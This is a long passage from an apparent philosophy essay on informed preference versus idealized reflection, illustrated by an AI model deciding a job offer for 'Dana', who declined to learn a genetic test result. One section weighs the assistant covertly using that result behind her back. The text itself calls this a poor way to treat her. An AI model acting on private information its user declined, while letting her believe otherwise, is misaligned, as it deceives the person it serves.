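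In *Strategic Ignorance in the Presence of Bystanders*, Grossman, Hua and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which a third person could force the information on a player. Almost half the players avoided the information and then had it forced on them, and most of these players changed their choice to benefit the other person, at a cost to themselves. Their informed preference was therefore to be generous, and ignorance had let them avoid acting on it.

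The evidence is limited because most participants in the meta-analysis were European or American and made a single choice in a laboratory, according to Big Think. A later experiment with nearly 8,000 people in 20 countries partly addresses the first limit. According to AlphaGalileo's *Guilt makes us more prosocial*, guilt was the strongest motive for helping others in every country, and avoiding the information was a way to avoid the guilt.

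### Beliefs that carry their own utility

The expected utility calculations so far have included what happens to Dana but not how she feels while she waits. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy added these feelings to expected utility theory in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001). In their model, people's beliefs about the future affect their utility now, so news can make them better or worse off before anything else happens.

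Suppose Dana has a chance p of carrying a variant that causes an untreatable disease, and f(p) is how it feels to live with that belief. If she stays ignorant, her feelings are worth f(p). If she takes the test, she will become certain one way or the other, and before she opens the envelope she can expect her feelings to be worth

p × f(1) + (1 - p) × f(0)

If f falls steadily as p rises, the two are equal. Equal increases in the risk then feel equally bad, so Dana has as much to hope for from the test as to fear. Disliking bad news therefore doesn't by itself explain why people avoid it. Dana loses by looking only if f falls slowly at first and steeply as p approaches 1, so that a rise in the risk from one half to certainty hurts more than a fall to zero helps. If the uncertainty itself torments her, f has the opposite shape and she should look. This fits the large share of British patients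 who took the Huntington's test to reduce uncertainty.

Suppose f(p) = -8p³. If Dana has an even chance of carrying the variant, her feelings are worth -1. Looking would change that to 0 if she learns she is safe, or -8 if she learns she will fall ill. The average is -4, so she expects to lose 3 by looking. If her chance of carrying the variant were 0.9, she would expect to lose only about 1.4, because she would have less hope to lose. This could help explain why people at higher risk of Huntington's get tested more often.

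The result also affects her decision. Suppose the firm cannot fail, and the job is worth 8 to her if she is healthy but -4 if she carries the variant, because she would fall ill far from her family. Accepting without looking is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (-4) = 2. If she looked, she would go only if she was healthy, which is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4. Looking would therefore improve her decision by 2 but make her feel worse by 3, so it is reasonable for her not to look. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which assumes that gathering evidence does not change the outcomes.

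Russell Golman and George Loewenstein added the role of attention in *Information Gaps* (2018). In their theory, a belief affects how people feel in proportion to how much they think about it, and learning something makes them think about it more. Dana may be comfortable with an even chance because she goes weeks without thinking about it. If the assistant kept asking whether she was sure she didn't want the result, it could cause much of the distress she was trying to avoid, even though it told her nothing.

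Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero propose a different mechanism, in which people imagine how much they could regret asking and how much they could regret not asking, then avoid the larger regret. For a 50-year-old who wonders when she will die, news of a very early death might lower her satisfaction with life by 50, while news of a long life might raise it by 20. Her possible regret is 50 if she asks and 20 if she doesn't, so she doesn't ask. The theory also covers people who avoid learning the score before watching a match because it would spoil the suspense. But the rule ignores probabilities, so under it Dana would refuse a test for a terrible disease even if she had almost no chance of having it. It also doesn't explain why testing for Huntington's rises with risk. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero designed the rule for cases where probabilities are hard to estimate, and they outline an extension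 for cases where people know them.

All three theories describe what happens when Dana herself learns the result, so none of them gives her a reason to mind if a program she never interacts with works out what a better-informed Dana would choose.

### The right not to know

European law protects a person's wish not to know, whatever the motive. Article 10 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, entitles people to any information collected about their health. It adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". The law may restrict both rights in exceptional cases in the patient's interests. The treaty's explanatory report gives the example of a predisposition to a disease that the patient could only take steps to prevent if she knew about it. The UK has not signed the convention.

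In the United States, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics first took the opposite approach. In 2013, it recommended that laboratories sequencing a patient's genome for any medical reason also check 56 genes for dangerous variants and report what they found, whatever the patient preferred. Patients who didn't want to know could avoid this only by refusing the sequencing. After many objections, the college changed its advice in 2014 so that patients could opt out of the extra analysis. It has since kept the opt-out and lengthened the list, which reached 84 genes in the 2025 version. The list covers conditions that doctors can do something about, so it doesn't include the Huntington's gene.

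People can use an opt-out only if they know there is something to opt out of. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), the High Court in London heard the case of a woman whose father had killed her mother. While he was detained in a psychiatric hospital, doctors found that he had Huntington's disease. His daughter was pregnant, and he refused to let them tell her. She found out by accident after the birth and later tested positive. She argued that the doctors should have told her, and that she would have ended the pregnancy if they had.

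Mrs Justice Yip held that the doctors had a duty to weigh the daughter's interest in knowing against the father's confidentiality. But she found that responsible doctors could have decided to stay silent, and that the daughter had not shown she would have ended the pregnancy. The daughter wanted to know, but another relative might not have. The doctors could hardly have asked either of them without revealing that there was something to know.

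Philosophers disagree about what could justify a right not to know. Roberto Andorno, in *The right not to know: an autonomy based approach* (2004), bases it on self-determination, since choosing not to receive information is a choice about one's own life. That choice can also protect a person from serious psychological harm. He thinks people have to claim the right explicitly, and that it is overridden when others would be seriously harmed. Tuija Takala also defends the right on liberal grounds. She argues that respecting people's autonomy means letting them run their own lives, even in ignorance, rather than making them as well informed as possible. Graeme Laurie thinks choice is too narrow a basis because it excludes people like the daughter in the London case, who can't choose whether to learn about something they have never heard of. He bases the right on privacy, understood as a space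 around a person's mind that others need a good reason to enter.

John Harris and Kirsty Keywood argue in *Ignorance, information and autonomy* (2001) that people can't appeal to autonomy to defend ignorance that leaves them less able to govern their lives. Someone who doesn't know how long they are likely to live can't plan sensibly for the years they have. They don't think anyone must force information on people, but they deny that the wish to avoid it outweighs other claims. They add that others may refuse the burden of deciding for someone who won't look at the facts. Rosamond Rhodes had gone further in 1998, arguing that if autonomy gives people the right to direct their own lives, it also gives them a duty to inform themselves, and that people owe genetic knowledge to relatives it affects.

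Takala's general argument is stronger. A person can have a right to direct her life without having a duty to direct it as well as possible. If she had such a duty, most of the Germans who didn't want to know when they would die would be violating it. Rhodes makes a stronger case about relatives, and Andorno largely agrees with her there. The remark about burdens applies to Dana. If she refuses to look at her result but lets an assistant that has it make her decisions, the assistant has to decide what to do with a fact she has declined to deal with.

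### Telling, imagining and acting

The assistant could tell Dana the result, estimate what she would want by imagining a Dana who knows it, or act on that estimate. A right not to be informed plainly forbids telling her. The imagined Dana suffers no distress, so estimating her choice does no harm of that kind, but the assistant has to read the result to do it, and Dana may regard that as an invasion of her privacy.

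The imagined Dana also has to choose for someone who won't know what she knows. If she had just read that she would fall ill, she might decline the job because she was in shock, or because she wanted to spend the time she had left with her sister. The real Dana won't be in shock, and she won't treat an ordinary evening with her sister as one of a limited number. Some of what the informed Dana would gain by staying at home therefore depends on knowing why she had stayed. The assistant should count only the benefits Dana would get without knowing about the illness, such as being near people who could look after her.

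If the assistant acts on the estimate, Dana may be able to work out the result. With the numbers above, it would accept the job if she was healthy and decline if she carried the variant.

| What the assistant does | Value of the decision | Value of her feelings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts without using the result | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| Tells her the result and lets her choose | 4 | -4 | 0 |
| Uses the result, and she never suspects | 4 | -1 | 3 |
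| Uses the result, and she works it out | 4 | -4 | 0 |

Using the result in secret is best for Dana, but once she can infer it from the assistant's behaviour, she is no better off than if the assistant had told her. An acceptance also reveals the result, because it shows that she is healthy. This would be welcome news, but she asked the assistant not to tell her.

Other reasons for declining would partly hide the result. Suppose the assistant would turn down one job in four for unrelated reasons even if Dana was healthy. After an unexplained refusal, she should raise her chance of carrying the variant from 0.5 to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. That is well short of certainty, but her feelings would still fall from -1 to about -4.1.

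The best row of the table also depends on Dana not knowing what the assistant does. If it asks for permission to use the result and she agrees, she has good reason to read something into a refusal. Using the result in secret would mean letting her believe that it doesn't, which is a poor way to treat someone whose main protection is being able to trust it. Her permission is more useful for choices that she would never notice or that have many possible explanations. For example, if the assistant is choosing between two similar flats for her and takes the one nearer a good hospital, she would learn almost nothing from the choice.

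Telling Dana only what she would be glad to have learned fails in a similar way. If she is healthy, the informed Dana would want her to know, since her feelings would rise from -1 to 0, but if she carries the variant, the informed Dana might well want to spare her. An assistant that followed this rule would pass on only good news, and once Dana understood the rule, she could infer from the assistant's silence that she carries the variant.

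Genetic facts are hard to hide. James Watson, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome published as long as the researchers removed the gene that indicates a risk of Alzheimer's disease and didn't tell him what it showed. Nyholt, Yu and Visscher then pointed out in *On Jim Watson's APOE status* (2009) that people could infer the missing part from the DNA on either side of it, and the researchers removed a much larger stretch. A relative's test can also reveal what a person chose not to learn. If Dana's grandfather had Huntington's disease and she tested positive, her result would show that her parent on that side almost certainly carries the gene too, even if that parent had chosen not to be tested.

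### What the wish not to know covers

Whether Dana's request also covers using the result depends on why she made it. If she only wants to avoid distress, she has no reason to object when the assistant uses the result in ways she will never notice. She might be grateful, as she would be to a friend who quietly steered her away from a restaurant where her former husband was having dinner. But if the assistant declined the job, she would certainly notice and ask why.

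Suspense is similar. Some expectant parents don't want to know their baby's sex. They wouldn't mind if a grandmother who knew it set aside suitable family names, but they would mind if she painted the nursery in a color that revealed it. Hope is harder to interpret, because it may be a feeling that Dana wants to keep or a way she wants to live. Oster and colleagues found that untested people planned their retirement as if they were healthy. On their account, people accept worse decisions to keep comforting beliefs, which suggests that they would welcome better decisions if they could keep the beliefs. But someone at risk may want to work, save and plan as if she had a long life ahead of her. If the assistant arranged her affairs around an early illness, she would no longer be living that way, even if she stayed cheerful.

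People who avoid a fact to stay impartial want it to have no influence. American courts normally keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury, and a clerk who read the record and then adjusted the verdict would defeat the purpose. Suppose Dana and her sister are both at risk, and they agreed to decide who would stay near their parents without looking at either result, so that neither sister could use it to bargain. If the assistant declines the job because of Dana's result, it breaks the agreement on her behalf without her knowing.

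The same is often true when a fact threatens someone's sense of who they are. In *Uncertainty about paternity*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero study men who don't want to know whether they are their child's biological father, although a DNA test could easily settle it. Such a man may be afraid of the answer, but he may also think that it shouldn't matter to a father. If his lawyer learned that the child was not his and drew up a will favouring a nephew, the man would never have to hear the news, but the lawyer would have let biological paternity matter, which the man refused to do. Dana may likewise not want to become a patient twenty years before she is ill, but if her assistant plans her life around the disease, she will in many ways be living as one.

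If people avoid a fact to escape responsibility for harming others, their wish not to know it gives the assistant little reason to leave it out. Suppose the test shows that Dana is likely to have sudden blackouts, and the job involves driving a bus. Her passengers are entitled to protection whether or not she wants to know the result. The behavior of the players who had the information forced on them suggests that she would probably turn the job down if she knew. The assistant should refuse to send the acceptance and be ready to tell her why. Some people have unselfish reasons for avoiding a fact, though. Grossman and Hua mention people who avoid learning how much they will give up by doing something kind, so that they won't be tempted to back out. Such people are rare, but an assistant that told them, or acted on the information, would be working against what they had decided to do.

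Ignorance can also give people an advantage over a company. British insurers may ask for the result of a predictive Huntington's test when someone applies for more than £500,000 of cover, but someone who has never learned her result has nothing to declare. If the assistant read Dana's result and then advised her to buy a large policy, she would benefit from it and could still say honestly that she didn't know it. She might welcome this, but the insurer could reasonably call it cheating.

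Finally, Dana may have declined the result because she was tired of forms or didn't trust the clinic. If she was overloaded, she would probably be happy for the assistant to deal with the result, since she uses it partly to spare herself such work. If she was worried about who would see the result, she may object to the assistant reading it at all. The assistant can't rely on the reasons people usually give. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists worries about children and fear of an unfavourable result among the reasons for declining a Huntington's test, along with a plain decision not to know, which could stem from any of these motives.

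The assistant could ask Dana whether it may use the result without telling her, but it has to ask before it reads the result. If it asks only after finding something that matters, she will learn the news from the question. It should also ask separately from any decision about the job. In the experiment with the informer, fewer than half as many players stayed ignorant when they decided whether to look and how to divide the money on separate screens. Dana may likewise not have thought about an answer she gives while hurrying to accept an offer.

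If the assistant has never asked Dana and can't safely ask now, it should leave the result out of both the estimate and its decision, unless someone else would be in danger. Several of her likely motives for not wanting to know would make her object to any use of the result. Even if she only wants to avoid distress, she could guess the result from a refusal, and that would harm her more than the better decision would help her. In this example, when the result is left out, accepting is worth 2 to her and declining is worth 0, so the assistant should send the acceptance.

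## How adding facts turns an informed preference into idealized reflection

Dana's assistant can decide about each of the six facts separately, but it then has to imagine a Dana who has taken in all the facts it chose. She could take in some of them easily, but would have to become a different sort of person to take in others. As the assistant adds facts, its estimate moves towards *idealized reflection*, which is what a person would conclude with far more knowledge, time, reasoning power and self-understanding than they have. People describe both informed preference and idealized reflection as "what she would want if she knew more", so it is easy to shift from one to the other without noticing.

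### From the bankruptcy to the argument

Adding the risk of bankruptcy requires the least change to Dana. The assistant changes one probability and leaves her memory, character and goals as they were. Loeb (1995) gives equally simple cases in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*. He would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison, and stop wanting to see a certain man hanged if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused.

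The genetic result can also be stated in one sentence. But the real Dana might be too upset to think about jobs after reading that she would fall ill, so the assistant has to imagine a Dana who reads the result calmly. This imagined Dana is steadier than the real one and knows something the real one chose not to know.

Dana may deny that her wish to go grew out of rivalry with her sister. The assistant can imagine telling her about the rivalry and predict the denial, or it can assume that she accepts the explanation. A commenter on *CEV*, an online post about extrapolating people's wishes, draws a similar distinction. One could imagine telling a Christian fundamentalist that God doesn't exist and predict an angry reply, or imagine him expecting the same events that the AI expects. If the assistant assumes that Dana accepts the explanation, the imagined Dana may be more honest about herself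 than the real one, and her wish to go may weaken.

No sentence can fully convey what the winters and evenings would be like for Dana, so the assistant has to give the imagined Dana either a much better imagination or memories of a place where she has never lived. Two years of such memories would also bring things like friends, a second language and the habit of getting up in the dark.

The imagined Dana can easily understand, as a prediction, that living there changes people's values. But to appreciate from the inside why long-term residents care less about promotion, she has to feel the attraction of what they care about instead. She then has sensibilities that the real Dana lacks, even if she also keeps her old values.

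Following the argument about what makes a life go well requires the most of her. She may need hours of concentration, some training in philosophy and a willingness to change her mind about something important. If the argument convinces her, it changes how she weighs everything else. She might decide that the bankruptcy hardly matters, or that acting out of rivalry is worse than losing her savings.

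None of these steps looks drastic. Suppose that each step, independently of the others, has a 0.95 chance of leaving the real Dana willing to accept the imagined Dana's choice as her own. The chance that she is still willing is about 0.74 after six steps and below one half after fourteen.

### A larger memory and a better mind

Anyone can keep six facts in mind, but full-information theories require many more, and the facts affect one another. For example, a long commute matters more if Dana is going to be ill, and not at all if the firm fails in its first month. Thirty facts that may each be true or false can combine in more than a billion ways.

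Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains that defenders of full-information theories give the informed person the capacity to understand all the information, as well as the information itself. In his example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned mathematics, discovered the joy of proving theorems, and now wants to work on a difficult problem. This desire has little to do with what would make the labourer's own life good. In Railton's version, the informed self advises the actual one, so what matters is what the mathematician would want for the labourer. Shemmer replies that the mathematician then needs a standard for adjusting his own desires to fit the labourer's life, and that the theory doesn't provide one.

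Sobel, whom Murphy quotes, objects more generally that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. For example, Dana may enjoy her work because it is just difficult enough for her. If she could do a month's work in a second, it's hard to see why she would want the job in either city.

Sobel also worried that an idealized person, after experiencing something close to perfection, might think the original would be better off dead. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky suggests that this reaction may arise because people typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain. If an idealized Dana rated her own life at 100, she might see a good job that the real Dana rates at 10 as a loss of 90. Yudkowsky would have her judge outcomes directly, using an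 accurate model of how the real Dana would experience them. This seems right, but removing an ordinary human way of reacting to change makes the idealized Dana differ from the real one in another way.

### Rosati's argument about other lives

People often think they could choose well between two lives if they knew what living each one would be like. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this ideal a "birds-eye point of view", from which a person could take in every point of view she would have in the different lives open to her. Rosati doubts that anyone could reach this standpoint, and argues that whoever did would have changed too much to settle what is good for the original person.

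Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, illustrates the first claim with a woman who hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. The woman's informed self needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, and that empathy may lead her to want the woman to be kinder. But if the actual woman has no empathy, she may not care what her informed self wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants it.

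Rosati assumes that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. As Shemmer quotes her, the news that you would want something if informed should "have pull for you", but a person might object that the informed self is "not really her". Rosati doesn't require the two to be the same person in the ordinary sense, and she would grant the informed self some authority if its standpoint addressed the concerns that led the person to seek advice. But she worries that becoming fully informed changes a person's character so much that nobody can be sure it hasn't acquired repugnant traits.

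A comparison between lives and flavours of ice cream illustrates Rosati's second claim. You can taste licorice and then peach without becoming someone with different tastes. But when you choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of not noticing them, you also choose whether to develop or stifle certain sensibilities. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to be so chameleon-like, in Norlin's word, that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

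Norlin thinks this shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against the usual version of the theory, because a person cannot experience an event from two conflicting points of view at once. Living the two lives in turn would not solve the problem, since the first would affect how the second felt.

Yudkowsky suggests a way to avoid this problem in his comment on the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He would rather it judged possible lives by his present values than by the desires he would have while living them. The imagined Dana could learn that residents stop caring about promotion without ceasing to care about it herself. But she would then understand their lives only from the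 outside, and the bird's-eye view was meant to remove that limitation.

Two other replies weaken Rosati's argument without defeating it. Norlin points out that it applies only to full information. Rosati might accept a theory on which the informed person knows everything the actual person is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her, even when they conflict with her other motives. If Dana has always wished she were more patient, she may accept the advice of a more patient Dana. Beaulieu's reply helps only with traits Dana already admires.

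### An argument as one more fact

Giving the imagined Dana plenty of facts but no new abilities may not avoid these problems, because conclusions people normally reach by thinking are also facts. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can, in principle, work out that White wins in four moves from a given position, or someone can tell them. In Yudkowsky's example, a person plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, he would see that three ropes and a teddy bear were enough. A friend who had already solved the problem could tell him this without the week of thought.

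The same applies to arguments about how to live. A complete set of facts about Dana may include the fact that some argument would persuade her to stay. If the assistant tells the imagined Dana this without giving her the argument, and she trusts her own judgement, she may reason that whatever would persuade her is probably right and decide to stay, reaching the conclusion of a long reflection without having done the reflection.

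How much she should trust the fact that an argument would persuade her depends on how easily bad arguments persuade her. Suppose she thinks the argument is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good one would persuade her 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 40 per cent. On learning that it would persuade her, she should put the chance that it is good at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or two thirds. If bad arguments would persuade her as often as good ones, she learns nothing about whether this one is good. If a skilled speaker could persuade her to go just as easily, a complete set of facts includes that too.

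For this calculation, the assistant needs a way to tell good arguments from bad ones that doesn't depend on whether they persuade her. If "good" just means that she would accept the argument after unlimited reflection, the assistant has to work out the result of that reflection first. An information set that includes every fact about which arguments would persuade her therefore contains idealized reflection, or something close to it.

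### Different orders and missing facts

Each fact that changes the imagined Dana also changes how she judges the next one, so the order in which she learns the six facts can affect her final view of what makes a life go well, even if every description is fair. If she hears the argument first, she may take the news about her sister as proof that she has been living badly. If she hears about her sister first, she may suspect that the argument appeals to her only because it would excuse her from competing.

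The assistant could leave out disputed facts to keep its own values from affecting the estimate, but that also involves a judgement. If it omits the rivalry, it assumes that a desire's origin doesn't affect how much the desire should count, and if it omits the argument, it treats her present view of a good life as good enough for this decision. For almost any missing fact, critics can say she would have wanted to know it, which puts pressure on the assistant to keep adding more.

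Adding a fact needs more justification than leaving one out. If the assistant adds nothing, it can rely on Dana's own request and ask her whether she still means it. Each added fact replaces some of this evidence with a prediction about what she would want, so the assistant should have a reason to add a fact beyond its truth.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky deliberately went to the other extreme with *coherent extrapolated volition*, his 2004 proposal for what a superintelligent AI should carry out on behalf of humankind. He summarized it as what we would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

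Only the first clause of Yudkowsky's definition is about facts, and he illustrates it with Fred's mistake about the two boxes. The second clause gives people more time to think, and he extends it to thinking better, as if with more neurons. The third takes account of how people would like to change. In his example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and has made up this reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. When the AI models a less hateful Fred, that Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wish doesn't include killing Steve.

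The clause about growing up together lets people influence one another, since nobody forms their views in isolation. "Coherent" means the AI looks for wishes on which people's extrapolated selves strongly agree. A strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. The post *CEV* argues that agreement will become harder to find as the extrapolation goes further. A Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way, but they would create very different universes if each could redesign ours.

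A later version, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, imagines that people know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, consider all the arguments and know themselves perfectly. It is intended for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are already very confident that they can give it complicated goals. The article acknowledges that even "know more" seems "complicated and value-laden". What people are imagined to know also grows with the AI's knowledge. If Dana's assistant used this version, each more knowledgeable version of the assistant would consult an imagined Dana further from the real one, even if nothing about her or the job had changed.

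### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky uses a second Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, to show how far adding facts can go. Someone asks what this Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need to learn many facts and several sciences, acquire new skills, face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Even a crash course would take years. Different possible Freds would probably write different AIs afterward, and Yudkowsky doubts that today's Fred would recognize any of them.

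"What Fred would want if he knew which box held the diamond" describes Fred with one corrected belief, while "what Fred would want if he knew how to write an AI" describes someone very different from the actual Fred. Some of the actual Fred's wishes still apply. For example, he wouldn't want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what either of those things is.

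Yudkowsky suggested three measures, which he called ad hoc, for such cases. One of them, *extrapolation distance*, is how hard it would be to explain a person's predicted wish to their present self, taking into account how firm the steps of the prediction are. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would need a long education before the wish seemed obvious, and he puts Fred's change of heart about Steve here. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible rather than outrageous. Yudkowsky wanted reasons for acting to weaken faster with distance than reasons for holding back.

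*Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. Suppose the assistant imagines Dana thinking about the argument a hundred times under slightly different conditions, and she chooses to go in 52 cases and stay in 48. Reporting that the idealized Dana wants to go would be misleading. Spread doesn't require distance, because someone's choice between two ordinary desserts can be equally unpredictable.

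*Muddle* is self-contradiction. In Yudkowsky's example, you wouldn't want a banana if you got one, but would complain if you didn't. Dana would be muddled in the same way if she would long for home after moving, but for the new city after staying. More information doesn't always resolve a muddle. In Arbital's example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could work out what this person would ask for if they knew their preferences were circular. But the answer might vary wildly with how the helper explained this, in which case the new knowledge would replace muddle with spread.

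Mistakes also become harder to detect as the imagined person gets further from the real one. Dana can correct a prediction about whether she would still accept if the firm had debts. She can't say much about what she would want after a thousand years of moral philosophy, so the predictor can easily substitute their own opinions for hers. One commenter on *CEV* parodied this by claiming that people reject his ideology only because of bad upbringings, neuroses or insufficient mathematics, which the extrapolation would correct.

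### Where a slope might have a break

Much of the change from Dana to an idealized Dana is gradual. Memory, time and skill at reasoning all come in degrees, and no particular number of added facts marks the point where she becomes idealized. The distance between Dana and her idealized self also comes in degrees, and it depends partly on what people are used to. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely altered their own minds, we would treat Fred's regret about Steve like his regret about choosing the wrong box.

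Still, calculating with Dana's ends differs from predicting how she would react. In his comment on the post by Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky describes separating a person's ends from their beliefs, replacing those beliefs with the AI's own, and working out the decision again. This is the strict rule about means, with no limit on the number of facts. The assistant could use a million facts about the firm's finances to improve one probability without imagining a Dana who remembers or understands any of them. But if it predicts what she would want after absorbing those facts, the imagined Dana's utilities can change, along with her memory, traits and standards. Using many facts therefore doesn't by itself turn an informed preference into idealized reflection.

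This also explains why some advice based on difficult science stays close to what a person already wants. If a stream contains a parasite, a helper can tell the hunter-gatherer Fred that the water will make him ill. Fred has to trust the helper, but he doesn't need to learn any biology to see why he should drink elsewhere. A helper can't always explain a new end so briefly, because Fred's present ends may give him no reason to adopt it.

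The boundary between informed preference and idealized reflection is less clear in practice, because people's minds don't contain a tidy list of ends. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an accurate model of how someone decides would be messy, and that extracting consistent utilities from it is not simple. Dana's ends may also not cover some of the outcomes that the assistant can describe, just as Fred's don't cover most features of an AI. The assistant then has to ask her or predict a preference that she hasn't yet formed.

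An example in Shemmer's article suggests another dividing line, between what the facts require and what they only permit. A person's informed self converts to a religion, although the information only permits the conversion. The informed self now wants the actual person to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for the actual person to do so just because of this. If the facts and Dana's ends together require her to decline, any two informed versions of her with the same ends and facts should agree. If they only permit her to decline, something else has made the difference, such as her mood or the order in which she learned things. This distinction explains much of the variation among informed versions of her, though people will often disagree about what the facts require.

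Norlin suggests drawing the line at what Dana is capable of knowing, but that line is less sharp. She could learn the language in two years and some philosophy in five, so where the line falls depends on how much effort the assistant allows her.

The first break seems the best of the three, but it does not divide Dana's six facts cleanly. The news that living abroad changes people's values can fall on either side, depending on whether the imagined Dana only hears about the change or goes through it. The assistant has less choice about where to place the argument about what makes a life go well. Unless that argument corrects a belief about means or shows Dana what she already wanted, it can affect the estimate only by changing the ends the estimate was supposed to be based on.

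## Rules for where to stop adding facts

Not every true fact about Dana belongs in an estimate of what she would want. Her assistant can't decide when to stop adding facts without knowing what they are supposed to achieve. Philosophers disagree about this, and one doubts that there is a good reason to add any.

### What better information is for

David Enoch's comparison with a watch comes from *Why Idealize?* (2005), which addresses philosophers who think things are good for people because people want them, but who count only what people would want if better informed. He argues that if the job is good for Dana because she wants it, accuracy can't be the reason for considering what she would want if she were better informed.

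According to Sobel, Enoch considers three other reasons for consulting an informed self. One is that it gives the right answers, but Enoch replies that many theories could be adjusted to do that. Another is that people already reason this way, since they try to picture an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth about what is good. The last is that our ordinary idea of value is confused and informed desires are a good replacement for it. Enoch concedes that his argument does not rule this out, and Sobel points out that several leading defenders of informed desires had offered their theories as replacements of this kind.

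Sobel answers that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real thing. If Dana imagines a quiet office but the job is in a noisy call centre, she wants a job that nobody has offered her. Accurate information makes her desire respond to the actual job. Enoch also worries that an informed self's desires may have too little to do with the actual person. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and that a visitor would be strange to refuse to ask because the desires they would form after hearing the answer seemed alien.

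Enoch was not persuaded, as he explained in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But an assistant only has to assume that Dana wants to accept the job that actually exists, as nearly everyone who accepts a job does. It doesn't need to know what ultimately makes a job good for her.

Sobel's reason for adding facts also limits which facts to add. It covers the firm's debts and the long winters, but not Dana's rivalry with her sister or a philosophical argument about how to live. Sobel notes that the philosopher David Lewis required only that the informed person imagine the options accurately, presumably because this doesn't require knowing every truth. Sobel also mentions a different reason for adding facts, which is that people are more rational the more true beliefs they have. That reason would set no limit, because any truth would make Dana more rational. He sets it aside because he considers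 it less faithful to what defenders of these theories had in mind.

The limit is not perfectly sharp. If Dana went abroad to outdo her sister, she might feel triumphant for a month and then wonder why she had come. Those feelings would be part of her life there, so they belong in the estimate even though the origin of her wish does not. One person may also be unable to picture every option accurately. In earlier work, Sobel gave the example of comparing all one's possible first kisses. After the first few, nobody could experience another as someone who had never been kissed.

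Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both sides of this debate overlooked that idealizing a person's desires can play very different roles in a theory. He thinks the central idea of subjectivism, the view that a person's good depends on their attitudes, does require idealizing those attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. His general point suggests that an assistant should choose which facts to add according to its aim. If it is trying to correct Dana's picture of the job, it should look for facts about the job, but if it is trying to find out which of two conflicting wishes matters more to her, more of those facts may not help.

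### An adviser who knows everything

Under Railton's rule, the estimate is based on what a fully informed adviser would want the actual person to want. The rule doesn't limit which facts the adviser knows. She knows about the debts, the rivalry and the genetic result, and has presumably heard the argument as well. The rule limits only the question she answers, which is about Dana's life rather than her own.

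Shemmer objects, though, that the rule gives the adviser no standard for turning her own desires into advice for Dana. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't show that doing so would be good for the neighbour. Likewise, the adviser's reasons for wanting Dana to work hard might have nothing to do with Dana's good.

Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for Dana, which is what the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer finds the same circularity in a more modest suggestion. Suppose the adviser has learned to love expensive wine but doesn't recommend it because her actual self wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. She is relying on an idea of what is worthwhile for her actual self.

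Dana's assistant can avoid this difficulty because it doesn't have to define what is good for her. It can tell the imagined adviser to serve Dana's present ends, and ask Dana what they are if it doesn't know. But then those ends determine the advice, and the adviser's unlimited knowledge matters only where it is relevant to them.

Shemmer's second objection is that the adviser's wish may be unreasonable. Suppose someone is about to drink what he thinks is gin, but the glass contains bitter lemonade, which he dislikes. His adviser would want him to want to put it down. If he still thinks it is gin, she is wanting his desire to change suddenly, with nothing in his own mind to explain the change. If she instead imagines that he knows everything she knows, he becomes just like her, and there is no longer any point in separating the two.

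### Advice that someone could justify

Shemmer therefore looks for a version of Railton's rule in which the advice makes sense to the person who receives it. The adviser may want something for Dana only if it would be rational for her to accept the advice on learning what it was. Dana needn't follow the reasoning herself, as long as someone she has good reason to trust could see why the advice is justified.

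The debts easily pass this test, because Dana could read the accounts or show them to an accountant. Three kinds of advice fail it:

- Some advice rests on an experience that has no connection with anything the person already wants. If the adviser loved vanilla ice cream when she tried it, this explains why she now wants it, but gives someone who has only ever had chocolate no reason to want it.
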